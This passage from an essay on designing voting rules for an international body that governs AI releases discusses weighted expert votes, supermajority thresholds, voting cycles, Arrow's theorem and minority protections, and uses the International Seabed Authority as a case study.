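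One response is to let everyone vote but give experts more votes. Shapley and Grofman showed in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that if people judge independently and both options are equally likely to be right at the start, each person's weight should be proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the person is right. Someone who is right half the time should then get no votes, and an expert who is right 80% of the time should get about 3.4 times as many as a member who is right 60% of the time. It would take four such members to outvote the expert.

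Nobody knows the values of *p* that the formula requires. People build up a record on questions that come up often and get clear answers, such as tomorrow's weather, but nobody has a comparable record on whether to release a model more capable than any before it. University degrees and job titles are poor substitutes. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are better judges of political questions than others, but he argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. A further difficulty in AI is that many of the people who know a model best work for the company that wants to release it.

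Experts have the best claim to decide narrow technical questions, such as whether a safety test was sound. A release decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and technical experts have no special authority on those questions. A body can ask an expert panel to estimate the risks and publish its reasons, then put the decision to a vote. But if every voter relies on that one panel, they may all repeat its mistakes, so the body should seek at least one independent second opinion on its most important decisions.

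### The cost of agreeing and the risk of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed choosing the required majority that minimizes the sum of two costs. Decision costs are the time and concessions needed to win enough votes, and they rise with the required majority. Exploitation costs are the losses a member can expect from decisions that others impose on it, and they fall as the required majority rises.

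Suppose 51 members of a body of 100 could pass a rule that puts the whole cost of inspections on the other 49. Requiring 67 votes makes this harder. If the higher requirement saves members an expected 20 units of such losses and adds 10 units of bargaining effort, it is worthwhile. If a further rise to 80 votes would save another 10 but add another 15, the body should stop at 67. Under unanimity, nobody can impose a rule on anyone else, but each member can withhold consent until it gets a favour. One half is special in this calculation only because two contradictory proposals could both pass if the requirement were lower.

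One body should probably have several thresholds. An emergency halt should need few votes, perhaps with a fuller vote soon afterwards, because delay can do serious harm when a model in training starts to behave dangerously. Publishing a model's weights should need more votes, because delay usually does less harm there and the people harmed by a mistake could not undo it.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same trade-off to states. They predict that states with similar interests will accept a lower required majority, since they have less to fear from each other. They also think that every voting system now in use is unsatisfactory, mainly because it is intellectually difficult to design one that is both efficient and fair to its members. In theory, they favour quadratic voting, in which a member pays the square of the number of votes it buys.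 One vote costs 1 unit and 10 cost 100, so members spend heavily only on what matters most to them. Posner and Sykes concede that this system may be too unusual for states to adopt soon.

States' actual choices broadly fit the theory. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's rough summary of the data, about 45% gave each state one vote and decided by some kind of majority, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted the votes.

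Blake and Payton estimate that a typical organisation with five founding members had about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity, compared with 25% for one with 15 and almost none for one with more than 40. Dealing with security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raised the chance of weighted voting by 76 points.

An AI body would have features from each of these groups. States regard advanced AI as a security matter, which favours unanimity. The body would need the few countries that can build advanced AI, which favours weighted votes. A worldwide membership would make unanimity almost unworkable. Blake and Payton recorded which rules founders chose, but not how well they worked, so their data can't show which of these considerations should take priority. They also recorded only the rule for each organisation's regular business, although many organisations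 have stricter rules for special questions.

Forethought notes that those stricter rules mostly concern money, security and changes to the organisation itself. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the weighted votes to amend its agreement or change members' quotas. Only the United States has more than 15%, enough to block either change by itself. The World Trade Organization requires three-quarters of its members to waive an obligation. NATO needs every ally's agreement, and in 2011 Turkey used this to delay the alliance's planning for military operations in Libya.

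Weak enforcement is another reason to require a large majority. An outvoted shareholder must accept the result because courts will uphold it, but an outvoted state can often ignore it. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* finds that when no outside power can make states obey, unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. An AI body that controlled something its members needed, such as chips or access to a shared model, could enforce its decisions and so could risk requiring a smaller majority. A body that only issues rules would have less reason to outvote the states that must carry them out.

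Consensus has become more common in international organisations, according to Gould (2016), who suggests that democratic governments like its opacity because it lets them bargain in private. The formal voting rule still matters under consensus, since members who know they would lose a vote have little reason to force one. But consensus is slow, and in a survey that Forethought cites, people who worked at international organisations thought it made those organisations worse at solving problems.

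### Deriving a majority from the stakes

When a vote is on a question with a right answer, a body can calculate the majority it needs from the harm a mistake would do. Suppose it is voting on whether to approve a model's release. A right approval gains 1 unit, a wrong one loses 100, and a refusal gains and loses nothing. Approval is then worthwhile only if it is more than 100 times as likely to be right as wrong.

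Each vote is a piece of evidence. If members are right 60% of the time, a yes vote is 1.5 times as likely when approval is right as when it is wrong (60% against 40%), so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A no vote divides them by 1.5 and therefore cancels one yes vote. All that remains is the lead, the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. If the odds are even before the vote, a lead of *m* votes raises them to 1.5 to the power *m*:

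- A lead of 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1, which is too low.
- A lead of 12 gives odds of about 130 to 1, which is enough.

Among 30 members, a lead of 12 requires a vote of 21 to 9, or 70% in favour. Among 193 members, the number of states in the UN, 103 to 90 is enough, which is only 53%. (The lead is 13 because an odd number of votes can't produce a lead of 12.) *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) derives the general formula, in which the odds after the vote are the odds before it multiplied by (*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the power *m*. It gives the example of a vote of 507 to 493, which is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0 because its lead is 14.

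A fixed fraction such as two-thirds therefore sets very different standards in different bodies. In the body of 30, it would be slightly too lax, because a vote of 20 to 10 would pass with a lead of only 10. In the body of 193, it would require a vote of at least 129 to 64, and a release that deserved approval would get that many votes only about 3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the numbers that go in:

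| Assumptions | Lead needed | Among 30 | Among 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members right 60% of the time, even odds beforehand, loss of 100 | 12 | 21 to 9 | 103 to 90 |
| Members right 70% of the time | 6 | 18 to 12 | 100 to 93 |
| Members right 55% of the time | 23 | 27 to 3 | 108 to 85 |
| Only one proposal in ten is right beforehand | 17 | 24 to 6 | 105 to 88 |
| Loss of 1,000 | 18 | 24 to 6 | 106 to 87 |

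A cautious rule is also more likely to block a right release in a small body. With the figures in the first row, 30 members would approve a wrong release less than once in a thousand times, but they would approve a right one only 18% of the time. The 193 members would approve a right one about 97% of the time. This is a strong argument for large bodies only if all 193 members have separate evidence, as the calculation assumes.

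If the members have all read the same briefing, which is right 70% of the time, even a unanimous vote cannot raise the odds above 7 to 3. The body would need odds of 100 to 1, and no voting rule can make up for evidence this weak, so it should refuse the release however many members vote for it. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that when jurors share their evidence, a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

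List's result also requires members to be equally good at recognising right and wrong approvals. Suppose they lean towards yes, approving 70% of the releases they should approve and 45% of those they shouldn't. Among 193 members, a right release would get about 135 yes votes and a wrong one about 87. A vote of 103 to 90 is much closer to what a wrong release would get, so it is strong evidence against the release even though a majority voted for it. With members like these, the share of yes votes matters as well as the lead.

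Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that the size of the majority also matters when nobody knows how good the members' judgment is. If 193 members were right 60% of the time, they would typically split about 116 to 77. A split of 103 to 90 suggests they are closer to guessing.

The threshold may also change how members vote. If approval requires unanimity, one member's vote decides the result only when all the others have voted yes. A doubtful member may reason that so many colleagues are probably right, and vote yes as well. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes a 1998 finding by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that a stricter rule for juries can backfire for this reason. The danger may be smaller than their model predicts, since many people vote for what they believe, and a discussion beforehand lets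 doubtful members voice their doubts.

Most importantly, representatives of states and companies often vote for their interests, and such votes are weak evidence of whether a model is safe. The stakes calculation is therefore most useful for a technical panel whose members have different evidence and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. A political body can use it mainly to check round numbers. If delegates propose a two-thirds majority for releasing weights, they can ask how accurate and independent the voters would have to be to justify that threshold.

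### Choosing the default

A supermajority requirement favours whatever happens if the vote falls short. Suppose all 100 members of a body vote on a large training run. If the developer needs two-thirds of the votes to start, 34 members can block the run, whereas the same number can let it go ahead if stopping it takes two-thirds.

| Votes | Two-thirds to permit | Two-thirds to stop |
|---|---|---|
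| 70 for the run, 30 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 60 for, 40 against | Does not | Goes ahead |
| 40 for, 60 against | Does not | Goes ahead |
| 30 for, 70 against | Does not | Does not |

When between 34 and 66 members support a run, the outcome depends only on the default. A supermajority requirement can protect a minority only if that minority prefers the default. If stopping a run takes a two-thirds vote, 34 supporters can impose the run on 66 opponents.

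Goodin and List argue that anyone who proposes such a rule has to justify both the default and the strength of the bias towards it. Criminal courts can justify a bias towards acquittal because most people think it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. A similar argument supports a strong default against publishing an AI model's weights, because publication is irreversible, and a weaker one against training runs, because a body can halt them later.

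Developers can reply that a refusal might make the world less safe if a less careful rival outside the body would catch up in the meantime. In that case, the calculation above was wrong to count the harm from refusal as zero. This is a fair point when such a rival exists, but any developer would make it, so a body could ask for evidence about the rival before lowering its threshold.

A time limit changes the default without changing the majority required. If a permit lasts six months, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win the two-thirds vote needed to cancel a permanent one. An emergency halt that lapses unless members renew it works the same way.

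It is also possible to have a supermajority with no default. Under what Goodin and List call a symmetrical rule, both permitting and stopping the run would take two-thirds, and anything in between would count as no decision. They show that this is the price of combining equal treatment of the options with a minority's power to block. A rule can have any two of the following properties but never all three:

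- A minority can block a decision.
- The rule treats both options alike.
- The vote produces a winner unless the two sides are exactly equal.

Simple majority rule lacks the power to block, an ordinary supermajority lacks equal treatment, and the symmetrical rule often lacks a winner.

Someone still has to decide what happens to the training run. Goodin and List suggest that a court could settle undecided questions by extending principles the voters have already accepted, or that each member of a federation could decide for itself. Leaving the decision to each member would suit rules on how schools use AI, but not rules on publishing model weights, because weights released in one country become available everywhere.

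Supermajority requirements are particularly awkward when a body can't function if no proposal passes. Moldova's parliament needed three-fifths of its members to elect a president in 2009. *Majority Decision* recounts that neither the Communists nor their opponents could get enough votes, and that parliament had to be dissolved after two failed elections. A body that can't do without a budget or a chair should allow a lower majority to approve one if the first attempts fail.

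### When there are three options

May's theorem covers two options, but a body discussing a finished model usually has at least three. The developer could release the weights, offer hosted access only (keeping the model on its own computers), or withhold the model altogether. Suppose 99 members form three equal blocs:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (33) | Release the weights | Hosted access only | Withhold |
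| Cautious (33) | Hosted access only | Withhold | Release the weights |
| Anti-monopoly (33) | Withhold | Release the weights | Hosted access only |

The third bloc would prefer that nobody had the model, but would rather everyone had it than leave one company in control.

Release beats hosted access by 66 to 33, with the support of the open and anti-monopoly blocs. Hosted access beats withholding by 66 to 33, and withholding beats release by the same margin. Every option loses to another by two to one. This cycle can arise even though each member's opinions are consistent.

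If the body votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

- Release against hosted access first, then withholding: the model is withheld.
- Hosted access against withholding first, then release: the weights are released.
- Withholding against release first, then hosted access: hosted access wins.

A chair who knows the members' views can get any of the three options by holding it back until the last vote. Members can counter this by voting tactically. In the first order, release would win the first vote but lose the second, leaving the open bloc with its worst outcome. If the bloc foresees this and votes for hosted access in the first vote instead, hosted access wins both. But even if all the members think ahead in this way, each order still leads to a different winner, so the chair can still get any of the three by choosing a different order.

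A rule that fixes the voting order in advance limits this power. The UN General Assembly, for example, votes first on the amendment furthest from the original proposal. Delegates can still argue about which amendment is furthest, or write proposals with the order in mind.

Cycles are less common than the example may suggest. If a large number of voters ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 9% of the time. Real opinions usually have more structure. The three options here run from most open to most closed, and most people who favour one end of such a scale would take the middle over the other end. If the anti-monopoly bloc ranked hosted access second instead of last, hosted access would beat both alternatives by 66 to 33. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if each voter has a favourite point on a single scale and likes options less the further they are from it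 in either direction, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option, at least when the number of voters is odd.

But AI questions often involve more than one scale. The anti-monopoly members care about both safety and the concentration of power, and hosted access does badly on the second. A body could vote on the two issues separately, but it might then approve a combination that few members want.

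### What Arrow's theorem shows

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever procedure can remove this kind of difficulty altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes his question as which procedures can turn people's preferences into a collective ranking of the options from better to worse. With three or more options and at least two voters, no procedure based on individual rankings meets all of these conditions:

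- It produces a consistent collective ranking, without cycles, from any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Voting on pairs of options meets all the conditions except the first, as the three blocs show. Plurality voting fails the third. If 40 members rank release first, 35 rank withholding first and 25 rank hosted access first, release comes first. But if most of those who want to withhold prefer hosted access to release, taking withholding off the ballot could put hosted access ahead of release.

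Arrow's theorem shows that each voting method goes wrong for some possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that every vote goes wrong, that all methods are equally bad, or that democracy is impossible, and it doesn't apply to majority votes between two options. If members' views fall along one scale, majority voting can meet Arrow's other conditions. A body that only has to choose a winner doesn't need a complete ranking, though similar problems affect methods that pick only a winner. A designer therefore has to decide which failure would do least harm.

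### Comparing voting methods

The choice of method can matter as much as the votes. Suppose 100 members rank the same three options like this:

- 40 members: release, then hosted access, then withholding
- 35 members: withholding, then hosted access, then release
- 25 members: hosted access, then withholding, then release

| Method | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Release | 40 first choices, against 35 and 25 |
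| Runoff between the top two | Withhold | Beats release by 60 to 40 |
| Condorcet | Hosted access | Beats release by 60 to 40 and withholding by 65 to 35 |
| Approval, if all approve only their first choice | Release | 40 approvals, against 35 and 25 |
| Approval, if all approve their top two | Hosted access | 100 approvals, against 60 and 40 |

Plurality is the easiest method to run, but here it picks the option that 60 members like least. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), Goodin and List extend May's conditions to more than two options and show that plurality meets them if the ballot asks each voter for a single choice. The problem lies in what that ballot leaves out, so their result is a reason to ask voters for more information.

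A Condorcet method asks members to rank the options and elects the one that would beat each of the others in a direct vote. It is good at finding a compromise, and because it compares every pair at once, the chair can't influence the result by choosing the order of votes. Its weakness is that no option beats all the others when majority preferences form a cycle. Most versions then use a fallback rule, such as choosing the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest. If the cycle comes from three equal blocs, this rule also produces a tie, so a further tie-break is needed.

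Under approval voting, members vote for every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most votes wins. Ballots can be counted by hand, and similar options don't split the vote, so the method suits a long list, such as 20 draft principles for a model's behaviour. But the winner depends on where members draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, as the two approval rows show, and members can draw it tactically. Approving only their first choice would work well for the 40 supporters of release if they expect everyone else to do the same, but badly if the other 60 all approve of withholding. Approval voting falls outside Arrow's framework because its ballots don't collect rankings, but that doesn't prevent tactical voting.

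The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda as pioneers of the field. Borda's method gives options points according to how each member ranks them. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, hosted access would win with 125 points, against 95 for withholding and 80 for release. The method favors options with broad support, but members can manipulate it by ranking a strong rival last or by proposing extra options that are slightly worse versions of their favorite.

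A Condorcet method is probably best for a choice like this one, with a few options and serious consequences. It would at least prevent a body from releasing a model's weights just because the opponents split their votes between two safer options.

Raising the required majority is another way to deal with cycles. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that, under certain conditions, a 64% majority rule always leaves at least one option that no other can defeat. They represent each option as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and assume that voters prefer options closer to their own ideal. They also assume that voters' ideals form a single cluster, becoming steadily rarer away from the centre. No alternative can then win more than a certain share of the votes against the average of the voters' ideals. This limit is 50% with one issue, 56% with two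 and 58% with three, and it never exceeds 63.2% however many issues there are.

This argument supports a supermajority somewhat below two-thirds, and it doesn't depend on protecting anyone. But it fails where opinion is polarised. The three equal blocs form separate clusters, and each option loses to another by 66 votes to 33, a majority of 66.7%, so a 64% rule doesn't prevent the cycle. With four blocs and four options, a cycle can have majorities of 75%. An AI body split between the United States and its allies, China and its partners, and countries that mainly want access might resemble these blocs more than a single cluster.

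A supermajority requirement also makes the default matter again. Suppose the 100 members choose hosted access by a Condorcet method, but under the rules a model stays withheld unless enough members vote to make it available. Hosted access beats withholding by 65 to 35, which is enough under a 64% rule. A two-thirds rule needs 67 votes, so the model would stay withheld.

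## Protecting those who are outvoted

A two-thirds rule protects any large enough minority that prefers the default, whether or not that minority needs protection. In a body that governs AI, two very different groups are likely to ask for protection.

A vulnerable minority has few votes and little other power. Examples include speakers of a language that AI models handle badly and religious groups affected by a model's rules on what it may say about their faith. States without an AI industry are also vulnerable. They make up most of the world's states, so they could win many votes if each state had one vote, but they become a minority when votes depend on money or when the founders admit only a few members.

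The strong minority is the handful of states and companies that build the most advanced models. They also have few votes, but unlike vulnerable members, who have to live with the result when they lose, they can withdraw and go on building models under their own rules. The body then has little left to govern.

A protection that serves one minority can harm another. Suppose that 6 of a body's 100 members host the leading developers, and 15 others have languages that models handle badly. A proposal to make developers test a model's safety in every member's language gets 80 votes to 20, with the 15 in favour and the 6 against. Years later, a proposal to abolish the tests gets 60 votes to 40, with the 6 in favour and the 15 against.

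| Rule | Introducing the tests (80 to 20) | Abolishing the tests (60 to 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds majority | Passes | Fails |
| Simple majority, with a veto for the 6 | Fails | Passes |
| Simple majority, with a veto for the 15 | Passes | Fails |

A veto for the developers' hosts gives the 15 the worst result in both votes. The two-thirds rule gives them the best result in both, but only because the 15 had 65 allies in the first vote and 25 in the second.

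The two groups also have different claims. The vulnerable can object that a decision would be unfair to them, while the strong can argue that the body will be useless without them, which may be true even if the decision is fair. A founder may have to accept both arguments, but a strong member that appeals to minority rights is usually bargaining.

### Losing nearly every vote

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano explains why persistent defeat is a problem even when every vote is fair. People disagree about the rules they should live under, and each person's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience, so nobody is neutral enough to decide for everyone. Giving each person an equal say therefore treats their interests as equally important in a way that everyone can see and check.

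A group can lose one vote and still have that equality. Christiano argues that a minority that loses nearly every vote lacks it, because its members have equal votes but almost no part in shaping the world they share with the majority. He concludes that the majority's decisions have less authority over them.

This can happen without any ill will, when the majority wants to help the minority but keeps disagreeing with it about how. A majority might vote every year for a generous budget to improve models in a small language, and each time spend it on translating foreign textbooks, when the language's speakers wanted models that knew their own law and literature.

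A body can use its voting records to detect whether a group is persistently outvoted. If a group had an even chance of winning each vote, and the votes were independent, it would lose ten in a row about one time in a thousand and twenty in a row about one time in a million. Members would have to name the questions that matter to them before the votes, since anyone can decide afterwards that the votes they lost were the important ones.

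A record of lost votes is not enough to show that a group needs protection, because a developer that opposed every safety rule might have the same record. Christiano's argument concerns groups that lose on most of the questions that affect their lives. A company that loses every vote on safety but chooses its own products, prices and research still has a large part in shaping the common world.

### When majorities change

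James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that the best protection against a majority was a large and varied country. He reasoned that a small society may have one dominant interest, whereas a large one has so many that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress the rest. People who lose one vote can then join the majority in a later one.

The political scientist Anthony McGann developed a related argument in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004). Suppose three blocs of 33 members have 90 units of computing time to divide. Blocs A and B vote themselves 45 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 50 units and keep 40, which is better for both. A, now left with nothing, can make C a better offer. Two blocs can always gain by changing the division. These voting cycles make majority rule unpredictable, but they also protect losers,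 because no majority can safely ignore them for long.

If a change needs 70 of the 99 votes, all three blocs must agree. If A and B already have 45 units each when this rule takes effect, they can block every new division and leave C with nothing indefinitely. McGann concludes that supermajority rules protect some minorities at the expense of others, and that simple majority rule gives the worst-off minority its best chance.

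His argument depends on members being willing to change allies. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the American law professor Lani Guinier described local elections where this didn't happen. White majorities voted as a bloc, so Black voters lost year after year. She proposed taking turns instead, and illustrated the idea with six children, four of whom want to play tag and two hide-and-seek. Her young son said they should play both.

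A body that governs AI could have its members take turns on any decision it makes repeatedly. If it commissions ten safety studies a year and the same 40% of its members always lose the vote on topics, those members could choose four of the ten topics. Taking turns works much less well for a single large decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

Whether Madison or Guinier is the better guide depends on how the body's members align. Ordinary majority rule may protect outvoted states well enough if states that oppose each other on safety often agree on access or cost, but it won't if states vote with the same allies on every issue.

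### Rights and courts

A body can exclude some matters from voting altogether. Its founding agreement might guarantee every member the right to withdraw, or forbid rules that make a model refuse to serve people because of their religion. A right can protect even one person without allies, which no method based on counting votes can do. But the founders may choose the wrong rights, and later majorities can't easily correct the mistake.

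Someone also has to decide what a right means in a particular case. Under judicial review, a court can strike down a decision that violates a protected right. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, sets out the best-known objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argues that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what they require. Judges disagree too, and they settle their disagreements by voting, sometimes five to four. Judicial review therefore lets a majority of judges, whom the public can't vote out, overrule a majority of elected representatives.

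Waldron also points out that the people who lose a vote on rights are often not the people whose rights are at stake. In the vote on language testing, the developers' hosts are among the 20 who lose, but an unsafe model would harm the speakers of neglected languages. A court that sided with the losers would leave those speakers worse off.

American history offers examples for both sides of the debate over whether courts should be able to overrule elected legislatures. In 1905 the Supreme Court helped employers by striking down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. In 1954 it ruled against racial segregation in schools, which elected legislatures had kept in place for decades.

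Waldron limits his argument against judicial review to societies with well-functioning elections, decent courts and a general commitment to rights. Most AI bodies would fail the first condition. A translator in Manila who has no vote on how an American model is governed can't hope to change the outcome at the next election, so a court may be the only place where her objection counts. This makes the case for judicial review stronger in an AI body than in an established democracy.

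Strong parties can use courts too. The International Seabed Authority has been investigating whether its mining contractors obeyed their contracts. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, took the Authority to an international tribunal over its procedure, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) reports that the tribunal ruled against a contractor's attempt to block the investigation. An AI company could afford a similar case much more easily than a group of its users could. A body that wants its court to serve the vulnerable would have to let organisations sue on their behalf and help pay for the cases.

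Courts are also slow. A ruling issued a year after a model's weights are released can't bring back the copies, so the court would need the power to suspend a release while it considers the case. A company could also use that power to delay a competitor's product.

### Powers to block a decision

Supermajorities, vetoes and concurrent majorities let a minority block a decision. John C. Calhoun, a US senator and former vice president, wrote the classic defence of the concurrent majority in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851). He argued that a majority could use the government to enrich itself at everyone else's expense. Under a concurrent majority, each major interest in society must consent, so he thought none could exploit another. He answered the objection that this would cause deadlock by arguing that people who must agree usually do, and gave juries as an example.

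Calhoun was defending the slaveholding South. His system of group vetoes would have given slaveholders a veto and the people they enslaved nothing, although no group in the country was more vulnerable. Whatever the designer's motives, a group's veto is used by its leaders, who may use it against people within the group. For example, a government could veto an AI rule on behalf of its nation while persecuting the religious minority that the rule was meant to protect.

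In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules don't treat members as equally capable of deciding, because they give more weight to the judgment of people who favour the status quo. Her other main objection is that these rules can't single out the minorities that need help. In a body of 100 with a two-thirds rule, the 15 members with neglected languages would need 19 allies to block a proposal. The 6 hosts of leading developers would need 28, but they can offer computing time and investment in return for votes.

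For changes to a constitution, Schwartzberg prefers procedures that slow a majority down without letting a minority stop it. For example, a body could require two simple majority votes a year apart, with a public consultation in between. Madison similarly warned in *Federalist No. 58* that supermajority requirements would transfer power to the minority, which could use it to extract concessions.

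Defenders of supermajorities can reply that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes desirable, as when a body is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The bias is harder to justify in a vote on widening access to models, because the status quo already favours the companies and countries that have them.

Negotiators have found ways to narrow blocking powers. Forethought describes a safeguard in the Council of the European Union, where a proposal normally needs the support of states with 65% of the population. A proposal that falls short of this can still pass unless at least four states oppose it, so the three largest can't block it by themselves. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, the five permanent members each got the veto they asked for. Smaller countries won a rule that a decision also needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the permanent members can't act without some of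 the others. With both rules in place, the Council is often deadlocked.

A body can also delay a vote while the two sides negotiate. The UN's trade and development conference, UNCTAD, has a formal conciliation procedure for this purpose. Forethought reports that members have never used it and that the blocs reach agreement informally. The option of conciliation may have encouraged them to compromise, but we can't tell from the fact that they never used it.

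### Voting by chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority has one of the most elaborate systems of minority protection in any international organisation. It came out of a dispute between many poorer states and a few rich ones. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). Industrialised countries had most of the money and technology for seabed mining, and many objected to the Convention's rules on it. Four years of informal UN talks on their objections produced a new agreement in July 1994.

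The agreement, in the text that the United Nations (1994) published, gives the Authority an Assembly of all its members and a Council of 36. The Council has these groups:

- Four major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed.
- Four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining.
- Four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land, including at least two developing countries.
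- Six developing countries with special interests, such as island states and states with large populations.
- Eighteen states chosen to give each region a fair share of the seats.

Each group of four forms a chamber, and all the developing countries in the last two groups form another. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 support.

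The developing countries' chamber gains much less from this rule. If it had 20 members, it would need 11 of them to block a decision, but any 13 of the 36 states can already do that by denying a proposal its two-thirds majority. Chambers help small groups most, and here the small groups are mostly states with an economic stake in the minerals.

Approval by default strengthens the chambers further. A commission of experts, which now has 41 members, examines each application to explore or mine the seabed and can recommend approval by a simple majority. If it does, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of its voting members, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

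| Decision, if all 36 Council members vote | What it takes | Fewest states that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary important decision | Two-thirds, and no majority against it in any chamber | 3 in a chamber of four |
| Reject a plan that the experts recommend | Two-thirds, and a majority for rejection in every chamber | 2 in a chamber of four |

In principle, 21 experts and two investor states could get a plan approved against the wishes of the other 34 states on the Council.

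The Assembly, where every member has one vote, can't easily intervene. On matters that the Council also handles, it can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back. Financial decisions must be based on recommendations from a committee of 15, which decides important questions by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on the committee until the Authority can cover its own expenses, so any one of them can hold up a budget.

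Cautious states do have one strong power. Under the Convention, the Council must adopt the rules for commercial mining by consensus, so a single member can block their adoption. By July 2026, 46 countries favoured a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Council again failed to finish the rules that month.

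But blocking the rules doesn't necessarily block mining. If a state asks for the rules because one of its companies intends to apply, the Council has two years to complete them. After that, the agreement requires the Council to consider and provisionally approve a pending application even if the rules aren't finished. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. Members disagree about how far this obliges them to approve a mine.

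Nauru also shows that vulnerable states don't always want the same thing. It is small and poor in resources and hopes to gain from mining, while other Pacific islands want a pause because they fear damage to the ocean they depend on. A chamber for small island states would have to choose between them.

### Why the United States stayed out

The agreement reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention came into force, which was the United States. The United States signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, one day after its adoption (United Nations, 1994), but has never ratified it and so has never been able to use the seat.

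Forethought's tentative explanation is that the United States wanted weighted voting. That can't be the full explanation, since an American government accepted the chambers by signing. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and in 2012 opponents of this one announced that they had 34 of the 100 senators, just enough to defeat it. They objected to paying royalties to an international organisation and to losing national sovereignty, and weighted votes might not have resolved those objections. The Senate's supermajority rule thus helped to keep the United States out of a body designed partly to suit it.

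Because the United States has stayed out, its regulators are free to issue their own permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied through its US subsidiary to mine in international waters under American law. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a court challenge after a US agency certified the company's exploration application. The company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority's secretary-general has warned that mining without the Authority's consent would break international law.

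In July 2026 the Council extended the exploration contract of the same company's subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources, preserving the firm's exclusive rights to explore part of the Pacific seabed. PINA reported that governments stressed that the extension was not approval of the firm's conduct and that the investigation remained open. The Council had limited discretion to refuse, because the agreement requires it to extend a contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to comply but couldn't finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control. The Authority had found that the subsidiary met these criteria.

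The case is a warning against relying on votes to keep strong members in an AI body. Generous blocking powers did not bring in the United States, and they weakened the Authority's control over the states that did join. An AI body may have more bargaining power, because a country that leaves could lose access to foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. The Authority has also never had to restrain an industry that was already making large profits, because seabed mining has not yet become an industry.

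### Opting out

An opt-out lets a member reject a rule for itself without stopping the others from adopting it. Forethought notes that a member of the World Trade Organization doesn't have to accept an amendment to its obligations, and that groups of members can make side agreements that bind only themselves. These arrangements avoid both deadlock and coercion, but they leave different members bound by different rules.

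Opt-outs suit only decisions whose effects stay within a member's borders, such as how freely a model hosted there may discuss religion. If most states limited the training of dangerous models, the states most likely to opt out would be the few able to train them.

Opt-outs also leave the decision to whoever represents the member. If a government opts its country out of a rule against religious discrimination, the country's religious minorities lose that protection without having any say. A body could limit this by allowing opt-outs only from rules that restrict a member's own people, and never from rules that protect them.

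Strong members can use the threat of leaving to pressure weak ones. When some countries resisted new commitments in the trade negotiations of the early 1990s, the major trading powers agreed to leave GATT and sign a new treaty that created the World Trade Organization. Countries that wanted to keep their access to those powers' markets had to accept the new terms. Their right to refuse changes under the old rules gave them little protection once the major powers had agreed to leave. Leading AI states could do the same to a body whose rules they had come to dislike.

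### Seats for the minority

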